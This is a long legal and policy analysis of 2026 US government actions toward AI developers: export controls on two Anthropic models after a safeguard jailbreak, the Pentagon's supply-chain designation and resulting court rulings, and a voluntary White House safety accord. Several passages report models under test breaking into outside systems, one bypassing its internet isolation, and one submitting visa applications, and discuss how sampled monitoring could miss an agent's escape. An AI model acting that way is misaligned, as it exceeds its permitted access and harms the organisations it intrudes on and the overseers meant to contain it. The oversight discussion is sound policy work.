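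The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because the weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards. The Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer safeguards. One possible reason is a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group could copy the model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

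The public evidence supports Anthropic's assessment of how dangerous the weakness was. A short pause on June 12 could still have been reasonable, because the checks came afterwards. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official interviewed in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), thought the security risks were real but the government's method was ad hoc. He argued that drastic controls would suit an actively hostile company, and that otherwise the government and the company should work together on a quick fix.

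### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. Over the next two weeks the company worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. Lutnick loosened the controls in two further letters:

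| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for every foreign person and destination | The same | Keep the requirement "until further notice" |
| June 26 | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No change | Change the list at any time |
| June 30 | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn | Reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments |

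Under the letter of June 26, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again but still needed a licence for Fable 5, even though it was the same model with stronger safeguards. American organisations also had to wait for official approval, although the rule applied to foreigners and did not require a licence to serve American citizens at home. In practice, the government was using an export control to select domestic customers. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic began restoring access only for the approved organisations.

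Lutnick based the final withdrawal on three commitments, which DW lists from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic would detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company described its undertakings in more detail on June 30:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
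- It will investigate significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

By then Anthropic had already restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations under the June 26 approval. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

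Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years, but Commerce could now restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke one. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the controls, points out that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, so a competitor with an equally capable model would not have to meet them.

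The new classifier may not satisfy the government for long. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, predicts in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix will be permanent. He also warns that strict controls encourage foreign customers to switch suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption. Anthropic also expects people to keep finding jailbreaks. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. A government could use such a scale to decide in advance how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

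### The two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It directs Commerce to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and lets the department use "interim controls" such as notifying a company by letter that it needs a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

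The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce's detailed rules under ECRA. It lets BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

Just Security explains that Commerce normally uses private letters to stop sales to particular customers. The June 12 letter covered all foreigners, including those that are not part of Russian military intelligence, such as a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for basing such a broad requirement on these grounds.

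Commerce can answer that the regulation also covers the risk of "diversion," and that the provider of an online service cannot see who is behind an account. A Russian officer could use a front company in Canada, so a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade. This argument is serious when a model has dangerous abilities and largely anonymous customers. But the same reasoning would support a worldwide ban on almost any online service that an intelligence agency might find useful, and it would leave "specific exports" with little meaning.

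### Is remote use of a model an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under the regulations, exporting includes sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a "deemed export."

When someone uses Fable 5, the prompt travels to computers that run the model, and the answer travels back. The user never receives the model's weights, so whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on which item is controlled.

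According to Rozenshtein, the weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad would be an export, and giving a foreign employee access to them in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But a control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers.

Commerce could instead treat the model's answers as the controlled item. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer containing working attack code might qualify. Release would be easy to establish because the user clearly receives the answer. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to develop. Most answers, such as a summary of a novel, would not qualify.

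To justify the whole June 12 order, Commerce has to argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to releasing it. This contradicts what the department had told industry for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology remains hidden.

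Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, it seems artificial to say that nothing valuable has left the country. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless also notes in the government's favour that export controls have always covered intangible technology.

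However, the regulations already take the opposite approach to a similar risk in ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, but the definition of a deemed export leaves out object code. Commerce could argue that distillation works better than this kind of reconstruction, but it would still be treating millions of ordinary conversations as exports because a few customers might copy the model.

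A bill in Congress also suggests that Commerce lacked the power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law was not enough. A court might give it less weight, since the D.C. Circuit gave none to a similar pending bill in *Changji Esquel*.

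ECRA may offer a stronger legal basis for a narrower order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that the Act also directs the president to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. Because that power covers what an American company does as well as what crosses a border, it might let Commerce forbid Anthropic to serve Russian military intelligence even if remote use is not an export. It would not justify cutting off every foreigner, and Lutnick's letter did not cite it as a ground.

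Under the rules in force in June, Anthropic's customers have the better argument that ordinary remote use is not an export. Commerce could try to change its position by publishing a rule, which would at least require it to define "release" and apply that definition to every developer.

### Did Commerce use the interim power properly?

The emerging-technology provision works in two stages, according to the text on FindLaw:

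1. The president leads a process in which several agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.
2. Commerce controls the export of the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which is the subsection that sets up that process.

Interim controls belong to the second stage. They let Commerce act before it has written a full regulation, but they do not clearly let it control a technology that nobody has identified. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* says Congress designed a "regular-order" interagency process with public comment.

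The government does not appear to have published any such identification of Fable 5, Mythos 5 or models like them. Commerce might cite the request for comments that Akin Gump discusses, but it proposed no controls there and only sought help in developing criteria. The statute also requires Commerce to consider the destination country and the likely users when it sets the level of control. It is hard to see how the department did this before imposing a single worldwide requirement.

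Even if Commerce misused the interim power, the letter might still be valid under its other legal basis, the military-intelligence regulation, because that regulation has no identification stage. The government would then have to justify applying the order worldwide under a rule aimed at a short list of countries.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the identification process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to regain access and who would decide. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick made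 his first exemptions.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said his bureau does not necessarily consult them on letters of this kind. An application to serve one foreign customer could therefore get more scrutiny within the government than the decision to stop service to all foreign customers.

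Kessler's answer fits the military-intelligence regulation, which does not mention consultation, but it fits the emerging-technology provision less well, because several agencies must take part in identifying the technology. Unless they had done so separately, his testimony undermines one of the two grounds Lutnick relied on.

Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing body. Anthropic says, however, that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Both accounts could be true, since CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, and strong safeguards can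 still have a serious gap. Commerce has not published an evaluation that would resolve the question.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order also came before the government had built the tests President Trump had called for ten days earlier in Executive Order 14409. At the hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer take part in the executive order's voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not. His reply is strong evidence for critics who call the review compulsory in practice, because the official in charge of export controls was presenting them as something companies could face if they did not volunteer.

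Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security, an awkward defence of the June order because it restricted a commercial AI model more severely than any published American rule had.

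### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but under the regulation officials start from a presumption of denial. An applicant must also provide all the information it has about the military-intelligence use of its product, which makes little sense for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Its customers could use the models again within three weeks, and a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer.

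The company would also have faced the narrow review that ECRA allows. To win, it would probably have had to show that Commerce broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, the test in *Changji Esquel*. The requirement for public comment when identifying a technology comes closest to such a prohibition, since Congress wrote that the process "shall" include it. Even then, Anthropic would have had to defeat the military-intelligence ground.

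A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA.

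Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials," which section 1702(b) of Title 50 protects from certain economic sanctions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But the emerging-technology provision does not let Commerce control anything described in section 1702(b). Legion's argument against controls based on that provision was therefore stronger than the essay suggests, provided that a court accepted a hosted model as informational material.

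Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. The court might have dismissed it as moot anyway. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's appeal over arms-export licences as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company's applications. Courts sometimes continue with a case if the government can easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion argue that its case should continue.

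In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not concede any legal error. Commerce can therefore still claim that a prompt from abroad is an export, that it may control a technology no agency has publicly identified, and that a threat from a few countries justifies a worldwide ban. The episode established none of these claims as law, so the next company to receive such a letter would have to contest all three from the beginning, and Commerce could again withdraw its order before a judge decided them.

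## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

No court ruled on the June export controls, but two courts have ruled on an earlier action against the same company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The dispute was about terms of use and procurement. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude and did not argue that the model was too dangerous to release.

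A federal court in California struck down one designation in August, ruling that it was retaliation for speech. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation 2-1.

### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and attack a target on its own.

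In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable," but that the Pentagon had other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. The dispute was largely about whether a supplier or the government should set the limits. Hegseth said that if the company did not accept the new terms within three days, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next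 day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

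### What a designation does to a supplier

Just Security describes the designation as a tailored power that lets the defence secretary override normal contracting to protect the most sensitive military systems. The supplier loses its contracts for those systems, and other contractors may not use its products in that work. For example, an aircraft maker could not build Claude into a fighter's targeting software but could still use it to answer airline customers. Hegseth's announcement would have forbidden both uses, but the government later conceded that no statute supported a ban that broad.

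The designation can harm a company's business well beyond military work. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

The Pentagon used two statutes that are challenged in different courts, which is why there are two judgments. Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010, covers the military's national security systems. The head of any executive agency can use section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing. CGTN (2026) reported that a designation under the 2018 law could spread to civilian agencies after a review. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, while a company can challenge a section 3252 designation in a federal trial court.

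### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, on March 26. On August 27 she issued a final ruling without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. She reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement together with the formal designation under section 3252.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

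Lin found that Amodei's public arguments about military AI were protected speech, and that officials had practically stated their motive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

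The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have led to the same result. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because he threatened the designation before Amodei publicly refused and offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the terms. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a supply chain risk. A refusal also explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using it.

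The security case for the designation was weak. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version, but the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, because they were still negotiating with the company and later talked to it about using Mythos.

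She found further violations:

- Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin read as covering secret attacks rather than open disagreement over a contract.
- The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, although it showed no emergency. This violated the constitutional right to due process.
- Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered less drastic measures, as the statute requires.
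- Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the negotiator on the other side of the dispute, wrote it instead.

Anthropic argued, citing the steel seizure case, that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not proved this, but she still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because its purpose was to punish speech. A retaliation claim can therefore succeed even when a company cannot show that the president lacked the power to issue the order.

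Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Courts usually cannot make the government keep buying from a company, even when they overturn an unlawful punishment against it.

### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

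The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that this history left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended."

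The majority rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found no due process violation, since the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then given Anthropic a fair chance to contest it.

At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth was legally required to seek less intrusive measures, and that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

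### Why the results differ

The formal standard of review explains little. Both courts asked whether the designation was arbitrary, whether the statute authorised it and whether it violated the Constitution. They disagreed mainly about these points:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
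| Source of the risk | Secret tampering, for which there was no evidence | Restrictions that might stop Claude from working as needed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Notice | Required before the designation | Sufficient afterwards |

The wording of the 2018 law helped the government because it refers to a "person", and an American company that openly limits its product is hard to call an adversary. Training a model to refuse requests could also count as manipulating how it works. However, "manipulate" is part of a general phrase that follows sabotage, malicious functions and data theft in a list, and such a phrase usually covers things similar to the items before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. If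 "manipulate" covers any design choice a customer dislikes, almost every software supplier is a potential risk.

The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security but still wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage. The majority considered uncertainty about the model sufficient and saw weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job.

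This affected how they interpreted the same events. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive raised questions with a contractor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. These details make sabotage look unlikely, but they do not fully resolve the majority's concern, because a commander may also worry about a model that refuses an order for reasons its developer has openly explained.

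The speech question is harder. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned whether declining a contract term counts as speech. The majority's answer is reasonable for Anthropic's refusal of the term, but Lin better explained the government's wider campaign, which included insults, a ban across all agencies and an attempt to get private companies to boycott Anthropic.

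### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress requires. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice only for an urgent national security interest.

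A recent precedent may help Anthropic's argument about notice. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in Hesai's case that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company." But the court left the label in place while the government corrected its procedure, so a win on notice alone might not remove Anthropic's designation.

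In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

For now both judgments stand. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' military work under the 2018 law, so Anthropic's California victory changes little for that work. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for unrelated business, though some may avoid it anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

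### A developer's power to set safety limits

Neither judgment requires Anthropic to change Claude. A developer can keep its limits if it is willing to lose the government's business, and its other customers still get the model with those limits. Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have gone further because Anthropic could not have escaped it by giving up its contracts. He did not carry it out, so neither court decided whether the government can force a developer to remove a safety limit.

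The D.C. Circuit's decision still makes such limits riskier for companies that sell to the government. The majority counted restrictions trained into Claude as evidence of a security risk, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The EU's code of practice lists this training as an example of a safety measure. The ruling also relied on the contract dispute and the disagreement over a military operation, so ordinary refusals may not be enough for a designation, but developers cannot be sure. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

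The government has a serious argument for having the final say over military uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier's private rules could fail soldiers at a critical moment. The America First Policy Institute objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a threat.

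The law against retaliation limits that second step, and it could matter for other decisions aimed at one company. Export-control letters, for example, are exempt from most ordinary review but can still be challenged on constitutional grounds. Retaliatory motive is hard to prove, however. Trump and Hegseth published theirs, but a more careful official could send the same order without comment. Developers also tend to explain their safety limits in public, so the government can say it objected to the limit and not to the explanation.

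Congress could protect developers more reliably. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post by a spectator at the California hearing in July, reports that a pending defence bill would prohibit designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Under such a law, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model whose limits it disliked.

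## The September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies

On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the company's chief executive and five other technology executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. The accord commits their companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Unlike the August framework for reviewing new models, it is public, but it is also voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

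### What the companies signed

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

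Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
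2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking followed a series of break-ins by models being tested. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Because the accord expressly covers training, it avoids the European dispute over whether safety duties apply before a model goes on sale.

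Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers already had controls of this kind, which sometimes failed. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

The board committee may be the more useful part of the accord, because staff could take safety warnings to directors as well as executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

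The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord adds that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that the companies will carry them out whether or not the law requires it.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding," a phrase with no legal effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing with him, called the document a statement of principles and of "commitments that are voluntary" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

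Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. This reasoning has some merit, since one company's disaster could bring regulation on all of them. But the published commitments don't let one company inspect another, and competitors are unlikely to volunteer their failures to each other. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments.

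A broken promise could still count as deception. The FTC would have an obvious case against a company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned, but would find it much harder to sue one that hired a weak auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the former venture capitalist Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's designation. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

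The Force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The 120 days began on October 15, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, so the report is due by mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability."

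The Force first acted before that meeting. According to the State Department, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The Force responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

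The Force cannot make this a legal duty on its own, though it sounds like one, and Congress has passed no law requiring developers to report rogue models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force's influence comes from its members' other jobs. Ferguson can investigate a company for deception, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier. The export-control letter of June also gives developers a reason not to ignore the warning.

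Stan reports that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could be valuable because officials had often learned of incidents late. But companies report problems more candidly when they don't expect the government to use the reports against them, and Anthropic has good reason to worry about how Michael would use its reports. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a separate working group on the accord.

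### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On December 3, after a meeting between the Force and the six companies, the White House published some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
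| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and assess whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The deadlines make the accord easier to verify, since anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named its auditor. The board review is a weaker commitment, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes that wording from the White House.

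The steps are in an awkward order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to be audited against. Its board can review compliance on the day those standards are due, before anyone outside has tested them. There is no deadline for completing the audit, so a company could meet every date on the list even if its audit is never finished.

### What would make the audit meaningful

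The accord's structure resembles that of American law on listed companies' accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. That law also restricts what else auditors can sell to their clients, requires published auditing standards and requires the annual report to include the auditor's opinion. The accord requires an outside auditor and specifies whom the auditor reports to, but leaves most of these details to the companies.

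The accord requires the auditor to be "independent" but does not define the word. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. With only six signatories, an audit firm that specialises in frontier models could not easily afford to lose one as a client. Reporting to a board committee helps because the findings then reach people other than the executives whose work is under review. It helps less at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

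The published commitments do not specify what the auditor may see. An auditor who saw only policies and summaries could confirm that a company has a monitoring system, but not that the system would catch an agent trying to escape. To confirm that, the auditor would need the logs, the unreleased model and permission to attack the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had some of this access when it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

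The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," meaning as the company intends. Suppose a company decides to check one in ten of the actions its agents take during testing. If its software does so, the company passes, even though an agent could break into a hospital's network through an action that was not checked.

Even this narrow test could have been useful in the summer of 2026, since the mechanism that should have isolated OpenAI's model did not work as intended. But the test cannot show whether a company's controls are strict enough. The signatories plan to write common standards at their regular meetings, so the companies under audit would also help decide what counts as passing. Deutscher mentions an outside standard that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

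According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and the published commitments don't require anyone to release the findings, even to the government. Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret, such as details of an unrepaired flaw in a model's safeguards, but they could still publish the auditor's name, what it examined and its overall conclusion.

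The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditor finds, which is the accord's firmest commitment on the consequences of an audit. But the accord sets no deadline for the fixes and does not require the company to pause training or delay a release in the meantime. An audit might matter more in a later lawsuit, because a victim could use an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. The risk of such a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to prefer a vaguely worded report.

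Illinois's new law goes further than the accord in that it will back its annual outside audits with penalties, though a developer still writes much of the framework that the auditor checks.

### The July 2023 commitments

The accord had a precedent. On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven companies had agreed to make sure their products were safe before release (Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023)). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These commitments were also non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*.

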